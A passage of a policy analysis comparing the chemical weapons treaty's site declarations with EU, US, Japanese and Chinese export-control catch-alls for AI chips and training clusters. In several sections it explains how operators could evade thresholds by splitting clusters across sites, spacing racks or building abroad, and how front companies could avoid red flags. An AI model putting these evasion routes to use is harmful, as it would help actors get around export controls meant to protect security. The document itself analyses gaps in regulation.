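The treaty also caps each country's annual inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted sites combined at three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections. Countries reach the maximum at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit no more than 2 percent of them in a year.

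### Few visits and late paperwork

The OPCW (2025), in its report on the year 2024, gives these figures for the chemical industry:

| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of those open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unlisted (Part IX) | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

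Unlisted plants make up 84 percent of all declarable sites. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every unlisted plant open to inspection once. An inspection of an unlisted plant took an average of about eight inspector-days, compared with 18 at a Schedule 2 site. Inspectors took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

These numbers are partly a result of the pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year until 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the treaty's annual conference, urged the organisation to keep to 241, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* also supported restoring that number. Even at 241 a year, a full round of unlisted plants would take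 about 27 years if they keep their present share of inspections.

The inspections of 2024 mostly turned up faulty paperwork. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but after 108 of the 200 visits they recommended that the declaration include more information, and 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. At three unlisted plants, inspectors found on arrival that the plant was open to inspection only because of a mistake in its declaration. The results are reassuring about the plants inspectors saw but provide very little evidence about undeclared plants, because the software can only pick from the list of declared plants.

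Many governments also report late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that had declared their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Six had nothing to report. For 2024, 76 states met the deadline and another 25 declared during the following year. Kuwait's declaration, which included its unlisted plants, arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. More than 90 members submitted nothing for 2024. Many of them probably have no chemical industry large enough to declare, but a missing declaration could also mean that a government hasn't counted its plants.

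Still, the gap among known sites is small, since states updated the entries for 99.5 percent of their unlisted plants in 2024. The reports on trade in scheduled chemicals are more worrying. The exporting and importing states both report the same shipment, and 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare showed discrepancies. Nobody files a second report on an unlisted plant's production, so similar errors would be harder to notice.

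The rule also brings in many plants that matter little for weapons, because tonnage is a crude guide to risk. A factory making 50,000 tonnes of formaldehyde on one dedicated line far exceeds the limit but would be a poor place to make nerve agent. A small multipurpose plant making 150 tonnes of fine chemicals could switch products much more easily, yet it may not have to be declared. The production ranges and brief description of activities give the OPCW only limited help in telling such plants apart. In 2024, member states were still discussing how well the selection of unlisted sites worked.

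Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW later raised 26 issues with that declaration. By March 2026 only seven had been resolved, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Syria was declaring weapons, not ordinary industry, but any system that starts from what the operator or government chooses to report faces the same difficulty.

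Any member of the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block it. According to the OPCW, no state had requested one as of October 2025.

### Declaring computing clusters

A compute version of Part IX would require the operator of every cluster above a stated capacity to declare it, regardless of its chips or their purpose. Governments would need a measure to replace tonnes. The closest match is the number of operations a cluster carried out during the year, because Part IX is based on a plant's actual production rather than its capacity. But an inspector can check a factory's declared output against its raw materials, deliveries and waste, while the record of what a cluster computed consists largely of logs that the operator controls.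 Installed capacity is easier to check because an inspector can count the servers.

Total TPP would work as a unit of capacity. The training run in the earlier example, 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, needs a peak speed of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Dividing that by a trillion and multiplying by 16 bits gives about 460 million TPP. The figure is the same whether the operator uses H100s, H20s or chips too slow for the US control list. An operator with slower chips would need more of them, so designing a chip to fall just below an export threshold would not reduce the total.

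Electric power is another possible unit. Outsiders can estimate it from a site's grid connection and cooling equipment, which would help them find undeclared clusters. But a limit in megawatts would treat chips less fairly, because a cluster of H20s uses more power than an H100 cluster with the same total TPP and so would reach the limit first. It would also cover data centres full of web servers, much as the 200-tonne limit covers formaldehyde plants. Governments could use power to look for sites and TPP to decide which of them must declare.

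Part IX's other features carry over with some changes. A lower limit for clusters with especially fast links between chips would correspond to the 30-tonne limit for PSF-chemicals, since those clusters are better suited to large training runs. But it would bring back a technical parameter that manufacturers can design around, as Nvidia did with the A800. Exemptions would have to depend on what the hardware can do rather than its current use, because a cluster of AI chips that forecasts the weather could quickly be switched to training a language model. Machines built only to mine bitcoin could safely be exempted because they cannot train one.

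The treaty's timetable would be too slow for AI compute. If an operator switched on a new cluster on 1 January 2026 and began the 100-day run at once, the run would end in April 2026. Under Part IX, the government would not have to declare the cluster until the end of March 2027, when the model might have been in use for most of a year. A declaration of capacity could be due when the chips arrive, or earlier, because the operator knows how many it has ordered.

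Even a prompt declaration, if its contents followed Part IX, would give the owner, location, main activities and approximate capacity, but not the customers who rent the machines or the models they train. A developer that rented parts of five clusters from five different companies would not appear in any of their declarations. A government could require companies to name their large tenants, but this would be a heavier duty than any that Part IX places on chemical companies.

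Inspections of AI compute would be weaker too. A chemical inspector looks for a Schedule 1 chemical, and chemicals leave residues. The OPCW detected a Schedule 2 chemical during special inspections of a Syrian research centre in 2018, and in 2024 it was still asking Syria to explain the finding. A finished training run leaves no comparable trace on the chips, and 120 hours is ample time to delete files. An inspector could confirm the size of a cluster but would have trouble establishing what it had been used for.

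A duty to declare computing capacity doesn't require anyone to define a forbidden kind of training. The chemical weapons ban rests on an agreed idea of what a weapon is. Governments have no such agreement about AI models, but they could still agree on which machines to count. The duty could also cover machines that never cross a border, such as a Chinese company's cluster of Chinese chips, if China took part.

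### Just below the line, or split in two

Suppose, for illustration, that governments set the line at 100 million TPP, or about 6,300 H100s or 42,000 H20s. An operator could legally stop just short of it and have no duty to declare. At 40 percent utilisation, its cluster could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 46 days, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 months. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 total about 32 million TPP, so they would also have been below the line.

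Splitting work across sites to avoid declaration is just as simple in theory. Part IX counts tonnes by site, so a company that makes 150 tonnes at each of two sites declares neither, although it makes 300 tonnes in all. An operator could likewise put 90 million TPP in each of two buildings in different towns and train a model across both over fibre links.

The two main remedies are for governments to add up all the capacity that one operator controls, or to count linked sites as one, as BIS did in its November 2026 rule. An evader would then have to conceal the common ownership or the link, which is false reporting and not just clever design. Neither remedy would help much against a developer that rents from several unrelated providers.

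The other remedy is to set the line far below the size that causes concern. Part IX does this to some extent, since the duty to declare starts at 200 tonnes and its reporting ranges go above 10,000. An operator would have to split the 460-million-TPP cluster into five pieces to hide it under a line of 100 million, and into 39 to hide it under a line of 12 million, the total that BIS uses in its November 2026 rule. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been well above the lower line. But 12 million TPP is only about 760 H100s, so many universities and medium-sized companies would have to declare, and inspectors would face the OPCW's problem of a very long list with few sites that matter.

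This tension would grow over time. A chemical treaty's limits can stay the same for decades, because two hundred tonnes of a chemical can do about as much harm today as in 1997. A compute version would need a way to revise its limits every year or two. A cluster of a given size can train a better model each year as methods improve, which is a reason to keep lowering the limit. But chips also get faster and cheaper, so the number of clusters above any fixed limit keeps rising, which is a reason to raise it.

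Honest operators would probably have less reason to stay below a declaration threshold than Nvidia had to keep its chips below the export thresholds. An operator just above the declaration threshold would have to fill in a form and occasionally admit an inspector, which may be less burdensome than splitting a cluster. Operators with something to hide would still have reason to stay below it, and they are the ones governments most want to find. But if most others declared, a large unexplained building with its own substation would stand out more.

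### Declaration and licensing compared

A declaration duty needs a size threshold, because otherwise every office with a server would have to report it. An end-use clause can do without one. If a supplier knows that ten unlisted chips are going to a missile laboratory, the sale can need a licence however small it is. The EU and US clauses differ in their wording and in what counts as knowledge, but both kinds of licensing differ from a declaration in broadly the same ways:

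| | Declaration, as in Part IX | Knowledge-triggered licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Size: a plant's output last year or, for compute, a cluster's installed capacity | The supplier knows of a forbidden use or user, or the government notifies it |
| Who bears the duty | The operator reports to its government, which declares the site to the other members | The supplier |
| Who learns what, and when | Governments learn the owner, place and rough size of every declared site, usually after the activity has begun | The licensing office learns about one sale, its buyer and its purpose, normally before delivery |
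| Must the activity wait for permission? | No | Yes, once the licence requirement applies |
| Domestic activity | Covered in every member state | Mostly outside, since the duty usually attaches to exports and re-exports |
| Typical failure | The operator hides or splits the site, or inspectors never visit it | The supplier is deceived or avoids finding out, and no official warns it in time |

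## Which end uses and end users the EU and US clauses cover

Even if a supplier knows that a Chinese company will use 10,000 unlisted chips to train a chatbot, the sale needs a licence only if a clause covers that use or that company. The EU and US clauses cover weapons, armed forces, intelligence services, covert surveillance, chip factories and supercomputers. Training a civilian AI model is not a weapons or military use, however large the model, so officials have had to control it indirectly.

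### The EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is the successor to the 1994 regulation and has its control list in Annex I. Article 4, the main catch-all clause, covers any dual-use item outside Annex I. It applies to three uses:

- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them, from development through to storage and even detection;
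- a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo;
- use as parts for military goods that someone exported from a member state illegally, such as spares for a smuggled helicopter.

An item has a "military end-use" only if the buyer builds it into goods on the member states' military lists, uses it as production, test or analytical equipment for such goods, or processes it in a factory that makes them. A chip for a missile's guidance computer clearly meets this definition. The definition is harder to apply to a cluster on which an army trains a model to plan its logistics, because the chips stay in a data centre and a general planning model is not obviously a military item. If engineers used the same cluster to design a fighter aircraft, a government could argue that it was analytical equipment.

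The military catch-all also requires an arms embargo, which the regulation defines as one imposed by a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's embargo on China rests instead on a political declaration that European leaders made in Madrid in June 1989, before the Council had such instruments. Read literally, the military catch-all therefore seems to leave out China, although not all member states have read it that way. It does cover Russia, which has been under a Council embargo since 2014. The part of Article 4 on weapons of mass destruction applies to every destination.

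As with the pump, the duty applies when the authorities notify the exporter of the end use or the exporter is already aware of it, and member states may extend the duty to exporters who only suspect it. If one member state requires a licence for an unlisted item, it normally tells the others, who must give the information "due consideration" but can still let their own exporters ship the item. Before approving a deal essentially identical to one that another member state has refused, a government must consult that state, but it may still approve the deal.

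Article 5 extends the catch-all to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. The items must be "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An ordinary AI chip does not meet that condition, even if the buyer uses it to train a system that tracks dissidents, though the finished tracking software might. Article 5 is still a useful precedent because EU lawmakers wrote it to address a harm unrelated to weapons.

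Under Article 9, a member state may ban or require a licence for the export of any unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security or human rights, without having to show what the exporter knew. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control advanced chip-making machines that were not yet in Annex I. Under Article 10, another member state can then require a licence for items on the published Dutch list, but only if it informs the exporter that the items may be put to a use of concern.

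A government that wanted to control chips for civilian AI training could probably do it most easily under Article 9. In practice it would write a national control list with a performance threshold, and manufacturers could design chips to fall below that threshold.

The regulation's rules on brokering and transit cover only items in Annex I unless a member state extends them to unlisted items. The regulation may therefore place no duty on a broker in Europe who arranges a sale of unlisted chips from one Asian country to a missile maker in another.

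### The US clauses, section by section

Most end-use and end-user controls in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are in part 744. The broadest of these apply to "any item subject to the EAR", which includes everything in the United States, US-made goods anywhere, and some foreign goods made with American parts or technology. A chip made entirely without American parts or technology is not subject to the EAR. But according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, BIS presumes that Chinese chips at 3A090 performance levels, such as some in Huawei's Ascend series, were designed or produced through a violation of US rules.

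The US list also has low-level entries for ordinary electronics (3A991) and computers (4A994). Exporters can normally ship these items to China without a licence, much like unlisted goods. An AI chip too slow for 3A090 usually falls into one of these entries. This classification matters because some end-use clauses cover these entries and others cover everything.

| Section | Forbidden use or user | Items covered |
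|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for weapons, military intelligence or advanced chip making | No US item needed |
| 744.11 | Parties on the Entity List | Usually any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.21, China and four other countries | Military uses and users | Only items in a separate supplement |
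| 744.21, Russia and Belarus | Military uses and users | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence uses and users of China, Russia and several other countries | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers in Macau or a D:5 country | Named entries for chips and computers, including 3A991 and 4A994 |
| 744.23 | Factories in the same places that make advanced chips | Any item subject to the EAR |
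| 744.23 | Production of chip-making equipment in the same places | Only items on the US list |

The weapons clauses in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), sections 744.2 to 744.4, are the closest to the EU's Article 4(1)(a). The nuclear clause goes further because it also covers certain civilian work, including isotope separation and the reprocessing of spent fuel, even at plants under international inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so the clause covers the activity without proof of a bomb programme. A government could in principle control frontier training in the same way, whatever the operator intends, if it considered the resulting model dangerous enough, but these sections contain no such provision for AI.

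Section 744.6 restricts what US persons do, not just what they export. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) explains that it applies even when their help involves no item subject to the EAR. An American engineer who tuned a cluster of Chinese-made chips for a Chinese missile laboratory would need a licence, even if no American product was exported. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the official online text, limits the section to activities that other parts of the rules do not already restrict. BIS added military intelligence to the section in January 2021, after Congress had authorised controls on support for foreign military intelligence services. The same engineer would not need a licence under the section's weapons and intelligence provisions to help a civilian Chinese laboratory train a language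 model.

The Entity List restricts exports to named parties. BIS and other agencies can add a party if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard does not require a weapons use. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Suppliers have since needed a licence to sell Zhipu any item subject to the EAR, including slow, unlisted chips for uses such as payroll. The Entity List can therefore cover a civilian developer's training runs, but only after officials have identified the developer, and a new company with a different name is not on the list until they add it.

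### Military users and military intelligence

BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, section 744.21, is a catch-all for Russia and Belarus but a list-based rule for China. A supplier needs a licence even for office chairs if it knows they will go to a Russian army unit, but for a Chinese unit it needs one only if the item is listed in a supplement to part 744. The supplement includes the low-level entries 3A991 and 4A994, so most AI chips below the 3A090 thresholds are probably covered, though much of the equipment around them isn't. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the rule for China to all items subject to the EAR, but the version of the section last updated that December kept the supplement.

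Section 744.21 is broader than the EU clause in other ways. A military end use includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the development, production or operation of military items. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, most government intelligence agencies, and any company whose activities are intended to support military end uses. The army's logistics cluster, which fitted the EU definition badly, falls under the US rule because the army is the user. BIS publishes a list of some military end users, but the list is not exhaustive for those inside the named countries, so exporters must check other buyers themselves.

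Military intelligence has its own, stricter section. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, section 744.22, covers any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for every application. Its Chinese end users include, but are not limited to, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end *use* must involve a military item, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, that supports one of these organisations. A general-purpose language model would not normally count as a military item, so in most AI cases the section would apply only if a military-intelligence end user were involved.

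None of these sections would cover the chatbot company from the start of this example if it has no military customers and is not on the Entity List. The size of the training run makes no difference, so a civilian run of 10²⁶ FLOP does not involve a forbidden use, even though a small model that steers an attack drone does. The EU and US texts both extend to items intended "in part" for a forbidden use, so civilian sales do not exempt a developer that also works for the army. But someone must still intend the military part, and the possibility that the army will later find the model useful doesn't satisfy the supplier's side of the clause.

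### The policy statement of May 13, 2025

BIS tried to connect civilian-looking training to these clauses in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It begins with a finding that training AI models on advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in D:5 countries and Macau. It then describes three situations that may require a licence:

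1. A supplier exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to a company such as a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
2. A company that already has such chips transfers them within a country, knowing that the recipient will use them for the same kind of training. BIS counts a change of end use or end user as a transfer.
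3. A US person provides support or a service, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

All three describe knowledge of the training and of where the customer is headquartered. The sentence introducing them adds the condition of knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user", so the statement, read as a whole, requires both.

Suppose a supplier sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia and knows that a Chinese retailer will train a shopping assistant on them. The supplier knows about the training but not about any weapons or intelligence use, so the clauses behind the statement do not require a licence, though other rules may if the chips are on the control list. If the supplier also knows that the retailer is building the model for the Joint Staff Department's Intelligence Bureau, both conditions are met.

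Lawyers have differed on how much the statement changed. In Morrison Foerster's two-step reading, a supplier must treat training for a customer in a D:5 country as a warning sign and investigate it, then assess whether it knows of a forbidden use. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* described the statement as a quiet expansion of the catch-all, because it puts cloud providers on notice about such customers and may let BIS impute knowledge to them. The text supports the two-step reading, since a general finding about what chips could enable is weak evidence of what a particular model will do. The practical effect may still be closer to the expansion Miller Chevalier described, because BIS warns suppliers not to "self-blind", and a cautious company may turn away Chinese training customers rather than try to prove their models harmless.

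BIS also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List, even if they have not committed a violation, for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for D:5 customers. That standard is much lower than "will be used for", and almost any capable model would meet it.

Section 744.22, which the statement cites as an example, covers an item intended for a military-intelligence use or user. In the three situations, however, the chips go to a data centre, and only the model reaches the intelligence service. Treating the model's use as the chips' use makes sense if the developer is training the model for that one client. It is harder to justify if the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download. A supplier might then be almost certain that some military office would use the model, much as military offices use popular word processors. If that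 were enough to trigger the controls, nearly every large open model from a Chinese developer would fall under the weapons and intelligence clauses, and BIS has not taken that position.

The country lists also differ, because Group D:5 includes places such as Somalia and Lebanon that section 744.22 does not name. For a customer headquartered in one of those places, the forbidden use could come only from the weapons clauses.

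The statement mentions chips and servers in the upper tier of the US entry, but its reasoning would also apply to a cluster of slower, unlisted chips, because the weapons and military-intelligence clauses cover any item subject to the EAR. The statement sets no minimum number of FLOP. It defines training as feeding a model large quantities of data while optimisation algorithms improve its performance, which would usually include reinforcement learning and distillation but not running a finished model.

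Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* still advised data centre operators in mid-2026 to take the statement into account. For listed chips, BIS has mostly stopped relying on the model's purpose. A separate rule, which BIS (2026) traces to November 2023, requires a licence when such chips go to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever those companies operate. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a similar rule for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to them. BIS would have needed that rule less if knowledge of the training alone had been enough to trigger a licence requirement in 2025.

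### A catch-all with a threshold inside it

The supercomputer clause comes closest to covering frontier training as an activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (section 744.23) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a chip or computer in one of the named entries will help to build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau justified the 2022 rule by pointing to military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. The clause applies even if the supplier knows of no such use, so it covers a sufficiently powerful machine that only forecasts the weather.

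The threshold applies to the finished machine rather than to each shipment, so a buyer who needs 5,000 chips cannot avoid the clause by ordering 500 from each of ten suppliers if the suppliers know what the chips are for. A replacement for one broken chip also needs a licence. The clause includes the low-level entries, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by designing a chip just below the 3A090 thresholds.

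The definition sets the threshold for a supercomputer at 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H800s, at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second each, meet it, as do the 4,500 H20s mentioned earlier. The H800 cluster is much more powerful for AI training, with a total TPP of about 47 million, compared with 11 million for the H20s. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, the H800s would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 98 days, while the H20s would need 14 months. Both clusters are far too small to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a reasonable time, so any single-site frontier cluster in China should in principle be well above the clause's threshold.

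DeepSeek's cluster for V3 is a harder case because the answer depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. Its 2,048 H800s had a combined 32-bit peak of about 137 petaflops, which is below the limit. Nvidia's chips also have a faster mode, called TF32, that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely. Counting that mode would put the cluster at about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. A manufacturer could also build a chip that does 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic very fast and almost no 32-bit arithmetic, and a cluster of such chips would stay below both limits at any size.

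The volume limit creates another difficulty, because whether a very large cluster meets the definition can depend on how its volume is measured. According to BIS's notes to the definition, 41,600 cubic feet corresponds to 400 racks of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. Dividing 200 petaflops by that volume gives about 4.8 trillion operations per second per cubic foot, so for a very large cluster the definition is in effect a density threshold. A rack with 32 H20s has a 32-bit peak of 1,408 trillion operations per second. Measured by the rack's own 104 cubic feet, its density is 13.5 trillion, well above the threshold. If the rack's share of the hall is 30 square feet of floor under a 12-foot ceiling, the density falls to 3.9 trillion, below the threshold.

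An operator could therefore argue that even the 196,000-chip H20 cluster from the earlier example is not a supercomputer, although its 32-bit peak is 43 times the threshold. BIS would probably respond by drawing the boundary tightly around the racks. An operator expecting this could space the racks further apart, though that would require more cabling and slow the cluster somewhat.

The clause covers only supercomputers in Macau or a D:5 country, so a simpler way to avoid it is to build elsewhere. A Chinese company's cluster in Malaysia is outside the clause at any size.

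BIS can fill some of these gaps by notice. Under section 744.23(b), it can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR going to a particular end user if there is an unacceptable risk of use in a supercomputer. This includes cooling units, power supplies and other items the named entries leave out. BIS seems to have used this power when it stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a supercomputer in China. The government did not have to show that Nvidia knew of any such supercomputer.

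The same section bases the licence requirement on how much the supplier knows. If a supplier knows that a factory in China makes advanced chips, it needs a licence for any item that will help make chips there. If it knows that the factory makes chips but can't tell how advanced they are, it needs a licence only for certain listed equipment, materials, software and technology. A clause for AI could likewise require a licence for everything going to a known frontier training site, but only for a shorter list of goods going to a large data centre whose work is unknown.

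### Japan and China

Japan widened its catch-all on 9 October 2025. Its clause for weapons of mass destruction already covered almost all industrial goods. Under its clause for conventional weapons, exporters had to check the use themselves only when shipping to countries under a UN arms embargo. For most other destinations, they needed a licence only if the trade ministry notified them. They must now check both the use and the user when they send certain higher-risk goods to most of the world. The ministry can also issue notices for shipments to trusted partners such as the United States and Germany, in case a buyer there plans to forward the goods. The new checks apply only to listed goods, as the US military rule for China does, and the catch-all still requires a connection to weapons.

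China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is more open-ended. Article 12 requires a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if the exporter knows or should know, or is told by the authorities, that they may endanger national security and interests or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. "National security and interests" could easily cover a foreign company's civilian AI training, and officials have almost complete discretion over whether it does. More detailed rules for dual-use items followed in December 2024.

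In October 2025 China's commerce ministry went further and named AI development as an end use in its new rare earth controls. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for research into AI with potential military uses. The controls applied to listed materials, so they were not a catch-all. The ministry suspended them a month later, until 10 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with the United States.

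## What a supplier must know before a licence is required

A catch-all clause that covers an end use applies only if the supplier has enough information about that use, and legal systems differ on how much is enough. Actual awareness is the highest threshold. Awareness of a high probability is also enough under US law, and grounds for suspicion are enough in most EU member states. The supplier needs no prior knowledge if the government sends an official notice, because the notice provides the information.

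### Actual awareness

Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter that is "aware" that unlisted goods are intended for a weapons use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether the export needs a licence. The regulation does not define "aware". In its October 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance exports, the European Commission took the word to mean positive knowledge, so the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. It added that exporters must gather enough information to assess the risk. The guidelines are not binding, and it is unclear how much research a court would expect of an exporter that says it did not know.

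The US weapons clauses have no notification step. An American exporter that knows of a weapons use needs a licence, and must judge for itself whether it knows enough for the clause to apply. The EU procedure leaves more of that judgement to officials, who may have intelligence that the exporter lacks. Officials can also let harmless goods, such as chairs for a missile factory's canteen, through without a licence.

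Actual awareness is hard to prove. If an exporter kept quiet, prosecutors have to show what it knew, usually from emails or witnesses, and an exporter that never asked questions leaves them little evidence. A clause that depended on actual awareness alone would therefore reward suppliers for knowing less about their customers.

### Awareness of a high probability

The US definition of knowledge deals with this problem by covering a supplier that has "an awareness of a high probability of [a circumstance's] existence or future occurrence", according to BIS, as well as one that is certain. Officials can infer this awareness if the supplier consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids facts it could have learned. The definition covers variants such as "reason to know" and applies to nearly all the export rules, including the weapons clauses. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school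 blog, notes that the standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and in US anti-bribery law since 1988. Companies subject to the anti-bribery law face a similar temptation, since a firm that pays a foreign agent may prefer not to ask how the agent wins its contracts.

The definition sets no threshold for "high probability". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not". It also proposed judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have known, and giving those who followed set procedures a safe harbour from liability. BIS never adopted the proposal, and the old wording is still in force.

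The wording of the knowledge standard could affect how many warning signs a supplier must see before it needs a licence. Suppose that one in 100 new data-centre tenants is a front for a weapons programme, and that each of several warning signs is ten times as common among fronts as among other tenants. A tenant with one sign then has about a 9 percent chance of being a front, rising to about 50 percent with two signs and 91 percent with three. Two signs would just meet a "more likely than not" standard, while a "high probability" might take three. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which they often aren't. A short trading history, a thin website and a lack of references may all mean that the company is new.

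It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. When BIS charged a manufacturer, Amplifier Research, with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog pointed out that the rules do not address when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. The law firm GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip-off is enough to establish knowledge when the recipient may never have read it. At a large chip distributor, a salesperson, an engineer and the credit department could each have some of the relevant facts without anyone putting them together.

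The clauses also depend on when the supplier knows of the forbidden use. The nuclear clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15*, applies if the supplier knows of it "at the time of the export or reexport". A supplier who learns of it a month after delivery has not broken the clause with that shipment, but would need a licence to send a replacement part.

### Red flags and self-blinding

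In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS explains how suppliers should apply the knowledge standard. A supplier first looks for red flags, which are unusual circumstances suggesting that a sale may be headed for a forbidden use, user or destination. If the information it receives contains none, the supplier can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the supplier must investigate. It can go ahead if it finds a good explanation. Otherwise it should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application, and wait.

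A supplier who ships despite an unresolved red flag risks BIS later inferring knowledge from it, although the red flag alone does not amount to knowledge. In its guidance, BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling salespeople to stop customers from discussing what a product is for. Such a policy does not protect the company and usually counts against it in an enforcement case. BIS adds that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so companies need a way for employees to report suspicious facts to senior staff.

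The list attached to the guidance has 29 red flags. The older ones, such as a customer who declines installation or names a freight forwarder as the final destination, suit machinery. The chip controls prompted several newer ones. One is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Another is a new customer's request for a product originally designed for a company since added to that list. A third is a distributor's order for equipment that the supplier would normally customise for the end user, when the end user is unknown.

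In May 2025 BIS issued 11 more red flags and seven recommended checks for advanced chips, which the law firm Crowell & Moring reproduces in full. The red flags include a customer with little or no online presence, a buyer that won't say where its parent company is based, and a cloud provider that cannot affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. The checks include looking up when a new customer was incorporated and whether it has the power and cooling to run the chips. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny. Crowell & Moring points out that BIS expects companies to run the checks on new customers even without a red flag, which goes further than the general guidance. But the May 2025 guidance concerns chips in the upper tier of the US list, so a distributor of unlisted chips has only the general guidance.

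Red flags work best against careless buyers. Because the lists of red flags are public, a front company can rent a proper office, build a convincing website and wait a year before ordering. Many honest start-ups can raise the same flags because they are new, little known and eager to pay early to secure scarce chips. Most red flags also suggest that a buyer is hiding something, but not what. This matters for unlisted chips because the buyer may be hiding a civilian use that no clause forbids.

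### Grounds for suspicion

Article 4(3) of the EU regulation lets member states extend the catch-all to exporters who have "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. The *Information Note* published in the Official Journal of the European Union in May 2026 lists 16 of the 27 states as having done so, including Belgium, where the rule applies in Flanders and Wallonia but not in Brussels. The other 11 include Germany, France and the Netherlands, which are among the EU's largest exporters.

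In most of the 16 states, an exporter with grounds for suspicion must obtain a licence, according to the national texts in the note. This is stricter than the EU's rule for exporters who are aware of a covered end use, which requires them only to notify the authority and lets it decide whether they need a licence. A distributor in Vienna with doubts about a buyer may therefore need a licence for a sale that one in Munich with the same doubts could make without telling anyone. A company with offices in both cities might be tempted to sell from Munich.

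The national texts mostly repeat the regulation's wording and do not define how strong the grounds must be. Suspicion presumably requires less than a high probability. In the example above, a 9 percent chance that a tenant is a weapons front might well be enough for suspicion, though not for knowledge under US law. "Grounds for suspecting" also seems to refer to the facts an exporter has rather than the conclusion it draws, so an exporter could have grounds for suspecting a weapons use without suspecting one.

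Member states have been more reluctant to apply the suspicion standard to concerns other than weapons. Only ten, again counting Belgium, apply it to unlisted cyber-surveillance tools under Article 5(3). Fifteen states have extended their rules for brokers to unlisted goods, including the Netherlands, which has not adopted the suspicion standard for exporters. Austria, Croatia and the Czech Republic require a licence for brokering unlisted goods only after the authority has informed the broker of the risk.

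A lower standard catches more forbidden sales, but also more harmless ones. Authorities receive more applications, and exporters may turn away unfamiliar customers because a small order isn't worth the wait for a licence. Both problems would be worse for chips than for most industrial goods, since general-purpose chips have so many uses that an exporter can often imagine a military one.

### Is-informed letters

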